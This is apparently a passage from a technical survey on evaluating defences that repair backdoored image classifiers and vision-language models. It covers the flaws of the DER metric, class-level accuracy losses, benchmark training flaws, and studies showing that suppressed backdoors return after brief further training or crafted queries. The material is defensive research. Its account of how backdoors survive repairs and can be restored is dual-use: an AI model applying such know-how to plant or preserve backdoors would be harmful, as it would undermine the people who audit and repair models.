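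$$\text{DER} = \tfrac12\,(0.9350 - 0.0201 + 1) = 95.7\%$$

Against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, SAU lowered the ASR only from 99.49% to 85.75%, while accuracy fell from 56.78% to 54.65%:

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac12\,(0.1374 - 0.0213 + 1) = 55.8\%$$

The second repair failed, since the trigger still works on about six images in seven. It scores above 50% because the formula adds 1 before halving, so a repair that changes nothing gets 50%. A score falls below 50% only when the loss of accuracy exceeds the reduction in ASR. Doubling the score and subtracting 100% gives the net improvement, which is 91.5 points for the first repair and 11.6 for the second.

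The highest possible rating also depends on how well the attack worked before the repair. On GTSRB, the BadNets model had an ASR of only 59.25%. SAU lowered the ASR to 0.01% and clean accuracy rose, but SAU's rating was 79.6%. The pruning method ANP got almost the same rating, 79.4%, against the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, although the trigger still worked on 39.99% of images.

The rating also gives one point of accuracy the same weight as one point of ASR. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of a WaNet model on Tiny ImageNet from 99.85% to 1.17%, but accuracy fell from 43.60% to 8.14%. The resulting model is nearly useless, yet its DER is 81.6%. Part of the drop in ASR may come from general damage to the model, as with the baseline in the f-FUM experiments that had both low ASR and low accuracy.

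The DER formula does not include robust accuracy. Of the two Input-Aware repairs in the table, fine-pruning has the higher DER, at 99.11% against 98.75% for Neural Cleanse, even though Neural Cleanse has the higher robust accuracy. The SIG repair has a DER of 99.84% despite a robust accuracy of 10.82%.

### Damage to individual classes

Clean accuracy is an average over classes, so it can hide large losses in a few of them. In September 2026, Song and colleagues measured those losses by comparing each class before and after repair. For class $c$ with clean accuracy $A_c$, the preservation loss is

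$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

The worst-class preservation loss is the largest $D_c$. The tail preservation loss is the average over the worst-affected fifth of the classes, or 20 classes on CIFAR-100. For $C$ classes, the general formula is

$$D_{\text{tail}} = \min_\eta\left[\eta + \frac{1}{0.2\,C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\max(0,\, D_c-\eta)\right]$$

At the minimum, $\eta$ is the loss at the edge of the worst fifth. The formula also works when the number of classes is not divisible by five. GTSRB has 43 classes, so the eight largest losses count fully and the ninth has a weight of 0.6.

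Averaging accuracy over classes can hide a drop in one class in two ways. If accuracy on one of 100 equally large classes falls by 25 points and the others do not change, overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points. If accuracy on another class also rises by 25 points, overall accuracy does not change.

Song and colleagues tested the BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. They ran each of six repair methods three times from the same compromised model, using a different clean set each time. For every run they saved several versions of the repaired model, discarded those with an attack success rate above 10%, and kept the one with the highest clean accuracy. They measured the class losses only after this selection, so the results describe repairs that would look good by the usual standards.

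| Repair and attack | ASR | Change in clean accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3, Input-Aware, CIFAR-100 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| ANP, BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| Fine-pruning, BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 3.74% | −0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 |
| I-BAU, BadNets, GTSRB | 0.01% | −1.01 | 10.95 | 29.44 |

In the first row, D3 almost eliminated the attack and improved overall accuracy, but in each of the three runs one class lost between 24 and 26 points. The 20 worst-affected classes lost 11 points on average. Since overall accuracy still rose, the other 80 must have gained about 3.7 points on average.

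A defender cannot find the damage by checking only the target class. That class suffered the 52-point loss in the ANP repair, but the target class was never the worst affected in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method. Different methods also damaged different classes. Song and colleagues compared the sets of worst-affected classes for pairs of methods and found a median overlap of 0.22, where 1 means identical sets.

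Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a repair changed whether the model was right on 20 images in every class, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst of the 100 classes would typically lose about 11 points, and the tail loss would be about 6. The fine-pruning result is not far above this level, but the 25-point and 52-point losses are. The study also did not test SAU or any method that raises a divergence between outputs, so it does not show how accuracy losses from those methods are distributed across classes.

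### What the repair does to a model without a backdoor

A repair procedure might reduce any model's clean accuracy, so a drop after repair is not necessarily caused by removing the backdoor. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed a control called TARE, named after the container weight that a scale subtracts. They train a twin of the compromised model with the same recipe and random seed but essentially no poison, repair both models in the same way, and call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare.

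BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins' training data contained up to ten poisoned images. Xu and colleagues used a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. The table gives average losses, in percentage points, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 over 11 pairs of models.

| Repair | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
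| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU lowered the twin's accuracy from 93.71% to about 91.0%, and the backdoored model's from about 91.7% to 90.3%. The twin's drop was almost twice as large because it started at a higher accuracy and both models ended at similar levels.

This makes it hard to measure the cost of removing the backdoor itself. Subtracting the twin's loss from the backdoored model's gives −1.31 points, which would imply that the poison reduced the cost of repair. Comparing the two models after repair gives a cost of 0.76 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that neither figure isolates the cost of removal, so they report both and do not correct the published costs.

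The cost of applying a defense to a clean model is useful to a defender who is unsure whether a model has a backdoor. If the probability of a BadNets backdoor is 10%, the expected cost of SAU is $0.9 \times 2.70 + 0.1 \times 1.39 \approx 2.6$ points, where 2.70 is the cost on a clean model and 1.39 is the cost on a backdoored one.

The control also revealed a flaw in the benchmark's training settings. Networks usually finish training with a falling learning rate, which improves final accuracy. For WaNet, Input-Aware and a third attack, BPP, BackdoorBench schedules the first learning-rate reduction for pass 100 of a 100-pass run, so it never takes effect. The resulting models are undertrained, and fine-tuning improves them whether or not they contain a backdoor.

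Xu and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the schedule. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the WaNet twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points with the original settings, but reduced it by 0.78 points with a schedule that lowered the learning rate properly. Giving BadNets twins the faulty schedule turned an average loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

Undertrained starting models partly explain why some repairs appear to improve accuracy. CGD, which uses CLIP as a trusted reference, gained 3.4 points on WaNet in its original evaluation. When Xu and colleagues reran CGD on a twin, it gained 2.43 points with the faulty schedule and lost 0.41 with the corrected one. SAU's gain of 0.92 points on Input-Aware also started from an undertrained model, which makes its average accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 look smaller.

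The DER conceals the problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero. Xu and colleagues calculated ratings from BackdoorBench's public results and found that this rule hid a gain in 13 of 15 cases with undertrained models, but in none of 25 cases with fully trained ones. When a benchmark ranks methods by how much accuracy they lose against a single attack, the starting accuracy cancels out because all the methods start from the same model. The starting accuracy still affects averages across attacks and claims that a method improves accuracy.

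### How the test conditions change the ranking

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, a dataset with over a million images in 1,000 classes. The best method on one dataset could be among the worst on another. NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100, with about 25% ASR, but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Metasift, which works on the data before training, gave only 9–13% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it was the only method that worked well on ImageNet-1K, with about 71% accuracy and at most 0.7% ASR.

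The ranking of the methods also changed with the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100, with 1% of the training data poisoned, the average ASR was 22.7% for Metasift and 33.2% for NAD. At 5%, it was 47.5% for Metasift and 20.5% for NAD. Ranking by ASR alone would favour AIBD at the 1% rate, where it had an ASR of 0.1% but a clean accuracy of only 2.9%.

Abad and colleagues also repeated one BadNets test ten times for each method. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the ASR varied widely for more than half the methods, so a single run can produce a misleading ranking. They used each method's default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates how well some methods could perform.

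Published results often lack the figures needed to spot such problems. One survey found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported the attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy was reported in 48% of the AI conference papers and 39% of the security conference papers, and running time in about 5% of all the papers.

The source of the clean images also matters. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) repaired a BadNets model using clean sets of the same size from different sources. The held-out images came from CIFAR-10 but were not in the model's training data, the synthetic images came from a generative model, and the external images were shrunken pictures from ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy after repair. NPD adds a layer that filters out the trigger's effect.

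| Repair | Held-out | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 90.20% | 87.82% | 79.66% |
| ANP | 89.03% | 88.44% | 82.74% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.72% | 86.19% | 76.42% |
| NPD | 87.85% | 87.30% | 84.33% |
| SAU | 86.79% | 88.50% | 79.87% |

A different method performs best with each source, although SAU's lead over ANP on synthetic images is negligible. The ASR was at most 3.23% in all of these tests, so the methods differ mainly in how much accuracy they kept. Methods that retrain all the weights lost the most accuracy on external images, so divergence-based repairs whose retention term relies on the same kind of data may also lose accuracy.

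Every method preserved accuracy best when it used clean images from the model's own training data. Many published experiments, including the original tests of SAU, use such images, so they may understate how much accuracy a defender would lose if they had to collect new data. However, unseen images sometimes helped remove the backdoor, and fine-tuning worked better against Blended with them than with training images.

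The same study proposes slightly adjusting external images so that the compromised model classifies them more confidently. This raised accuracy from 76.42% to 85.06% after fine-tuning and from 79.87% to 83.98% after SAU, and the ASR stayed below 1.3%. The adjustment could add something like the trigger to images of the target class, but the researchers found no sign of this when they checked.

BackdoorBench reduces some of these differences by giving researchers the same code and settings. The extended version by Wu and colleagues covers 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences, across four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates. But flaws in a shared benchmark carry over to the studies that use it. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences against installed backdoors and found that 13 reused BackdoorBench's compromised models. None of the 48 mentioned that three of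 the benchmark's attacks produce undertrained models.

Another BackdoorBench default chooses how many neurons ANP removes by checking the ASR on test images. This check requires the trigger, which a real defender would not have. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that did not depend on the ASR, ANP's cost to the BadNets twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem in their SAU experiments by using a fixed threshold for ANP.

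### A minimum set of measurements

An evaluation of a divergence-based repair should report at least the measurements below. They describe the model immediately after repair, so testing whether the backdoor can return requires further experiments.

- The ASR before and after repair, separately for each attack and over several runs. SAU's failure against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet is obvious from an ASR of 85.75%, but less so from a DER of 55.8%.
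- Clean accuracy before and after repair, including any gains. The DER gave 81.6% to a model that classified only 8.14% of clean images correctly, and it hid the gains that exposed the undertrained models.
- Robust accuracy, alongside the accuracy of an unpoisoned model on the same triggered images. Without it, SAU's repair of the SIG model looks almost perfect, even though 89% of triggered images received a wrong label other than the target.
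- The worst-class and tail losses, with enough test images per class to rule out chance. Overall accuracy rose in the D3 repair that cost one class about 25 points.
- The loss of accuracy when the same repair runs on an unpoisoned twin. For SAU, this was 2.70 points, compared with a reported cost of 1.39.
- Results with clean data from a second source, and on a second dataset. SAU's accuracy was 88.50% with synthetic images and 79.87% with external ones, while NAD did well on CIFAR-100 and badly on ImageNet-1K.
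- A run with the same clean training but no divergence term. When SCRUB tried to undo indiscriminate poisoning, training on the retained data alone recovered more accuracy than the full method did.

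## Whether a repaired model still contains the backdoor

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the trigger no longer works on the repaired model as it stands, but the weights may still encode what the model learned about the trigger. A repair suppresses a backdoor if it stops the trigger from changing the model's outputs. It removes the backdoor if the model would also relearn the attack no faster than a model that never had the backdoor would learn it.

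### How identical outputs can hide different weights

Suppose one unit in a network outputs $h(x) = 1$ when the white patch is present and 0 otherwise, and the network's score for "airplane" is $s(x) + v\,h(x)$. In the compromised model $v = 10$, so the patch determines the answer. A repair that lowers $v$ to 0 disables the trigger. The model then gives the same outputs on every image as a model with no patch detector, so every divergence between the two models' outputs is zero, and they have the same ASR, clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

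The detector is intact. The derivative of the airplane score with respect to $v$ is $h(x)$, which is 1 on a patched image. In a model without the detector, this derivative is 0, and the model would have to learn to recognise the patch before it could link the patch to a label.

In this example, no loss defined only on outputs can remove the detector once $v$ is 0, because the detector's weights then affect no output and their gradient is exactly zero. Real repairs rarely bring such a weight to exactly 0, but the gradients of Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) and of a maximised Jensen–Shannon divergence also shrink as the two models' predictions come to differ. This protects clean accuracy, but it may also end the repair while the weights are still close to the compromised model's.

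In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether output matching removes an unwanted ability from small language models. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained a copy of the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, using KL divergence, until the divergence was close to zero. As a control, they trained a randomly initialised network to match the same outputs. When they trained all three models further on Korean, the copy of the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which progressed at similar rates. They found the same pattern when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

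The two students had the same target and loss, and both reached a low divergence. They differed only in their starting weights. This is strong evidence that the problem comes from starting with the compromised weights, and that a better divergence would not solve it. However, the experiment did not involve a backdoor, and a language is a much broader ability than a response to one trigger.

Lee and colleagues also propose UNDO, a compromise between repairing a model and training a new one. UNDO first suppresses the unwanted ability, then damages the weights by shrinking them and adding noise, and then trains the damaged model to match the suppressed one. More damage makes the removal more durable but requires more computation for retraining. At its strongest setting, UNDO prevented relearning of the ability as effectively as training from scratch on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.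 A defender who tried UNDO on a backdoor would need to suppress the backdoor well first, because students trained only to copy a backdoored teacher in the DHBE experiments often inherited the backdoor.

Unwanted behaviour can also return without anyone trying to restore it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training examples. Accuracy on those examples fell to about 50%, then recovered to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retained data alone. Backdoors may not return as easily, because triggered images resemble the retained data less than these ordinary examples do.

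### Repaired classifiers after further training

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues repaired image classifiers with five published methods, briefly trained each repaired model on examples from the original attack, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) again. Two of the five methods were FST, which fine-tunes the model while shifting its internal features, and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger.

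The study's two controls were a model that had never contained a backdoor and exact purification, an ideal repair in which the defender knows the trigger and trains on triggered images with their true labels. The table gives averages over four attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 5% of its training data poisoned. It also includes PAM, the repair that Min and colleagues developed in response to their findings.

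| Model | ASR before further training | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |

The ASR before further training did not predict how much of the backdoor would return. FST had the lowest ASR of the five published repairs, the same as the clean model's, but its backdoor came back almost completely.

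The comparison needs a clean model because any network will learn a backdoor if it sees enough poisoned data. Min and colleagues kept the exposure small for this reason, and report that somewhat more would have raised the clean model's ASR considerably. The test therefore measures how much more readily the repaired model learns the backdoor than the clean model does. This difference also varied with the network. On the larger ResNet-50, models repaired with I-BAU regained an ASR of only 17.9% for BadNets, compared with 100% on ResNet-18.

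### Distance from the compromised model

To find out why exact purification held up, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the compromised one:

$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{comp}} + t\,\theta_{\text{repaired}}$$

The interpolated model is the repaired model at $t = 1$ and moves back towards the compromised one as $t$ decreases. For the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) tended to rise above 20% once the compromised model's share exceeded one half. For exact purification, the ASR was still 2% or less at that point and began to rise only when the share exceeded about 80%. The ordinary repairs had stopped closer to the compromised model along the interpolation line.

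Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar pattern with forgotten examples. The distance between the original and repaired weights, and how the loss changes along the line between them, predicted how well a model resisted relearning those examples. Weight distance is a poor guide to a model's current behavior, but when training starts from the compromised weights, it seems to provide information about the repair's durability that the outputs do not.

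Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) uses this idea. Before each update it takes a step of length $\rho$ from the current weights $\theta$ towards the compromised ones, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to $\theta$. It minimises

$$L\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\theta_{\text{comp}} - \theta}{\|\theta_{\text{comp}} - \theta\|}\right)$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy with the true labels, on clean images and on images carrying a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF. In the patch-detector example, suppose that only $v$ can change and has fallen to 0. With $\rho = 4$, PAM evaluates the loss at $v = 4$, where the patch may still change the answer, so it keeps lowering $v$ below 0. The detector survives, but the model is now further from the point at which the trigger works.

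PAM lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7% in the setting of the table. It was less robust to further training in a few other cases, such as SSBA on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR afterward was 14.3%. Min and colleagues used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10. They suggest choosing $\rho$ based on clean accuracy, which a defender can measure.

### The 2026 replication with SAU

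*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds SAU and its own method, BI-BAU, to the methods in that study, and tests more attacks. The table gives the average ASR before and after further training, over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and nine on GTSRB. The ideal repair again uses the true trigger.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | GTSRB |
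|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8% → 77.7% | 20.9% → 85.5% | 9.3% → 45.6% |
| ANP | 17.1% → 51.4% | 34.7% → 82.0% | 10.6% → 63.5% |
| PAM | 12.9% → 45.2% | 14.8% → 64.6% | 0.0% → 31.9% |
| BI-BAU, target class known | 4.0% → 16.7% | 5.3% → 13.5% | 7.8% → 12.5% |
| Ideal repair | 0.4% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 4.2% | 0.0% → 0.4% |

The 12.5% for BI-BAU is the mean of the nine individual results. The published average, 11.26%, appears to divide their sum by ten.

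Zhu and colleagues write that the ASR of the existing repairs they tested rose above 80% in most cases. For SAU, 16 of 29 results were above 80%, a slim majority. Nine of the ten Tiny ImageNet models exceeded 80%, but only two of the nine GTSRB models did. On GTSRB, the ASR of the BadNets backdoor stayed at 0.01% after further training, while on CIFAR-10 it rose from 3.0% to 96.9%. The GTSRB models used a different network, VGG19, so the dataset may not be the only reason for the difference.

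Some of SAU's high ASRs also came from repairs that had already failed. Against SIG on Tiny ImageNet, for example, its ASR was 84.9% before further training. The developers of a competing method ran these tests, and SAU did worse in them than in its original evaluation, even on the usual measures. The BadNets result on CIFAR-10 is harder to discount because that repair had clearly succeeded by those measures.

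PAM's results also fell well short of those in its own paper. Harder attacks explain part of the gap, but PAM also did badly on BadNets, where its ASR on CIFAR-10 reached 58.1% after further training, compared with 3.9% in Min and colleagues' experiment. Even the ideal repair clearly failed against one attack, Refool, which adds a reflection to the image. The repaired model's ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.6% to 70.8%. The table has no clean model for comparison, so it is unclear whether the ideal repair left part of the backdoor in place or whether any network would learn this attack quickly.

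### BI-BAU's definition of complete unlearning

BI-BAU, short for Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, starts from a definition. Zhu and colleagues treat the model's history as three tasks in a row, learning to classify clean images, learning the backdoor, and unlearning the backdoor. Unlearning is complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as the clean model from the first stage, on clean and triggered images alike:

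$$f_{\text{repaired}}(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x) \quad \text{for every clean and every triggered } x$$

This is a stricter behavioural standard than a low ASR or high robust accuracy, but it concerns only outputs, so the model with the disconnected patch detector would meet it. The theory behind it treats the network as linear in its weights, with fixed internal features. Under that assumption, two models with the same outputs on these images would respond identically to further training on them, and suppressing the backdoor would be the same as removing it. In real networks the features change during training, which is how the detector formed.

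From the definition, Zhu and colleagues derive a condition on the repair. Let $\theta_c$ be the clean weights, $\theta_b$ the weights after the backdoor task and $\theta_u$ the weights after repair. The repair should undo the change that the backdoor made:

$$\theta_u - \theta_b = -(\theta_b - \theta_c)$$

The repair task should therefore move the weights in the direction opposite to the backdoor task and orthogonal to the clean task, so that it leaves clean outputs unchanged. For example, a model might have two weights, the first controlling clean accuracy and the second controlling the backdoor. If the clean weights are $\theta_c = (3, 0)$ and the backdoored weights are $\theta_b = (3, 2)$, the ideal repair subtracts 2 from the second weight. Overshooting by one unit would still leave the first weight unchanged. If learning the backdoor had moved the weights at 60 degrees to the clean direction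 instead of 90, the same overshoot would shift the first weight by 0.5 and could harm accuracy. The backdoor and clean tasks are entangled in this way in SIG and Narcissus, two attacks that poison images without changing their labels.

Zhu and colleagues call the condition necessary, but their derivation shows only that it is sufficient for the repaired model's outputs on triggered images to match the clean model's. The outputs also match if the repair leaves behind a change in the weights that does not affect them, as suppression does.

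### A KL term across two different inputs

The defender has neither the clean model nor the triggered images. BI-BAU therefore searches for a perturbed image $\tilde x$ that the compromised model assigns to the target class but a clean model would still label correctly, using the current repaired model in place of the clean one. SAU instead searches for images that the compromised and repaired models misclassify in the same way.

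Part of the search objective keeps the picture recognisable. Let $p$ be the repaired model's output distribution and $q$ the compromised model's. With the published settings, the search lowers

$$0.2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde x) \parallel q(x)\big) \;-\; 0.8\,\log p_y(\tilde x)$$

The KL term compares the repaired model's output on the perturbed image with the compromised model's output on the clean image. The compromised model is usually correct on clean images, so the KL term trains the repaired model to match that output. A disagreement objective compares the two models on the same perturbed image and trains the repaired model to differ from the compromised one.

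Suppose the compromised model's output probabilities for airplane, dog and truck are (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) on a clean picture of a dog and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) on the perturbed one. The table gives both KL values for three possible outputs of the repaired model on the perturbed picture.

| Repaired model's output | KL from compromised output, same perturbed image | KL from compromised output, clean image |
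|---|---|---|
| Airplane (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.00 | 3.32 |
| Dog (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 2.46 | 0.03 |
| Truck (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 2.46 | 3.32 |

Raising the divergence on the same image rules out "airplane" but does not favour "dog" over "truck", whereas lowering the divergence from the clean output favours only "dog". Here BI-BAU resembles the methods that move outputs towards a trusted answer, except that it uses the KL term to choose the image. As in SAU, its weight update contains no divergence between outputs.

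Another term in the search rewards perturbations that shift the network's last internal representation in the direction in which the compromised model's final layer differs from the repaired model's. A setting $k$ controls the preferred angle between this shift and the image's clean features. The angle is 90 degrees at $k = 1$, 108 degrees at $k = 0.8$ and 162 degrees at $k = 0.2$, so a low $k$ favours perturbations that cancel the clean features.

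The weight update then trains the repaired model to give the true label on clean and perturbed images, with two penalties on the weights themselves. One discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images. The other is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\theta_b - \theta)^\top F\,(\theta_b - \theta)}$$

where $F$ measures how strongly each weight affects the compromised model's outputs on the perturbed images. This penalty equals 1 at the start and falls as those weights move away from their compromised values. It can therefore keep changing the weights after the outputs are already correct, which a loss on outputs cannot do.

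An ablation on four CIFAR-10 attacks splits the terms into two groups. Group A contains the KL and label loss in the search, along with the penalty that protects clean weights. Group B contains the internal-representation term and the penalty that moves weights away from the compromised model.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.1% | 5.3% | 65.7% |
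| With group A | 87.1% | 10.2% | 74.6% |
| With group B | 80.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| With both | 84.2% | 1.6% | 5.5% |

Group B accounts for nearly all of the repair's durability. The group with the KL term mainly preserves accuracy, and on its own it left the backdoor slightly easier to restore. The ablation does not test the KL term separately, but it gives no evidence that the divergence removes the backdoor.

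### Results, costs and failures

BI-BAU also has a version for defenders who do not know the target class. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly better than the targeted version, with an average ASR of 12.5% after further training. On Tiny ImageNet it did worse, at 31.9%, and failed on two of the entangled attacks that motivated its design, SIG (96.7%) and Narcissus (66.7%).

In the main tests, the version of the method for unknown targets reduced clean accuracy by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, 7.4 on Tiny ImageNet and 2.8 on GTSRB. On a vision transformer, it reduced clean accuracy by 8.1 points, and the BadNets backdoor's success rate still returned to 55.0%. The added computing time is a smaller concern. Twenty passes with a ResNet-18 took 418 seconds, compared with 308 for standard training.

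Zhu and colleagues say that an attack could defeat BI-BAU if it entangles clean and backdoor features strongly enough. They built such attacks by training triggered images to resemble the target class inside the network. The ASR after further training averaged only 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points, to about 75%. They have tested BI-BAU only on image classifiers and CLIP, and say that adapting it to large language models may depend on the architecture and the task.

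The experiments used $k = 0.8$ for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and two adaptive attacks. They also changed the learning rate and one of the penalty weights depending on the attack. A defender who does not know the attack cannot choose between these settings, so the comparison with SAU, whose published procedure has no such adjustments, probably favors BI-BAU.

### Looking for traces without further training

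Inspecting the model directly would avoid having to recreate the attack. Zhu and colleagues compare the activations of backdoor-related neurons in the repaired and compromised models on triggered images. On their rescaled measure, a clean model scores 0.12 and the compromised model 0.88. Across seven CIFAR-10 attacks, models repaired with SAU averaged 0.115 and those repaired with BI-BAU averaged 0.108.

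Zhu and colleagues take BI-BAU's low scores as evidence that it fundamentally removes the backdoor, but SAU's scores are almost as low. For BadNets, SAU scored 0.17 and BI-BAU scored 0.15, yet after further training the ASR was 96.9% for SAU and 3.6% for BI-BAU. Activations similar to a clean model's therefore don't prove that the backdoor is gone either.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, look at the weights instead. They study models that answer questions about images, where the attacker has fine-tuned a small part of a publicly available model. Subtracting the public weights gives the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made. Yang and colleagues compare its main directions with those from a few steps of fine-tuning on clean data. Most pairs of directions differ by less than 30 degrees, but a few differ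 by more than 70, and these carry the backdoor. Their method, OrthoPurify, subtracts the part of $\Delta W$ along those few directions, collected in a matrix $D$:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{comp}} - \Delta W\, D D^\top$$

This lowered the ASR to near zero. Four other repairs, based on fine-tuning or pruning, left at least 93% of the change along these directions, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. None of the four uses a divergence between outputs. Keeping only the suspicious directions also gave a low ASR, so the backdoor also depends on directions that the measure leaves out. The measure also requires the model's weights from before the attack, which the buyer of a complete image classifier would not have.

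### When the difference matters

The recovery tests arguably assume too powerful an attacker. Someone who can retrain the deployed model with poisoned data could plant a new backdoor anyway, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that changing its weights is not practical for a real attacker. The clean-model control partly answers this objection, because the same exposure gave the clean model an ASR of 2.7% and most repaired models more than 80%. An attacker with only slight influence over later training would therefore gain much more if the model contained a suppressed backdoor than if it contained none.

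Min and colleagues also developed a version of the attack that changes the triggered inputs and leaves the repaired model's weights alone. It raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 by an average of 66 points. They describe it as needing only queries, but they also used the outputs of a further-trained copy of the repaired model to prepare it, and an ordinary user of a service would not have those. The average ASR was 32.1% when the defender had used a different repair from the one the attack was prepared for. In the replication, this kind of attack reached an average ASR of 45.7% against SAU on CIFAR-10 and 5.8% against BI-BAU with an unknown target, compared with 1.5% for the ideal repair. The threat from queries alone is plausible but less well established than the threat from further training.

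The distinction matters most when a repaired model will keep learning from data that the defender does not fully control. A company might download a model, repair it and fine-tune it on customer data or images from the web. In federated learning, the client that planted the backdoor may still participate after the repair. Publishing the repaired weights is similarly risky, because anyone can train them further and pass the result on. A public service that allows unlimited queries is more exposed than one that limits queries and monitors them for unusual patterns.

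Suppressing the backdoor may be enough if the model's weights are fixed, its operators are trusted and access to it is restricted. The attacker's trigger no longer works, and these conditions largely rule out the methods that these studies used to restore the backdoor. If the operators later fine-tune the model, they should assume that it may still contain the backdoor and repeat the safety tests afterwards.
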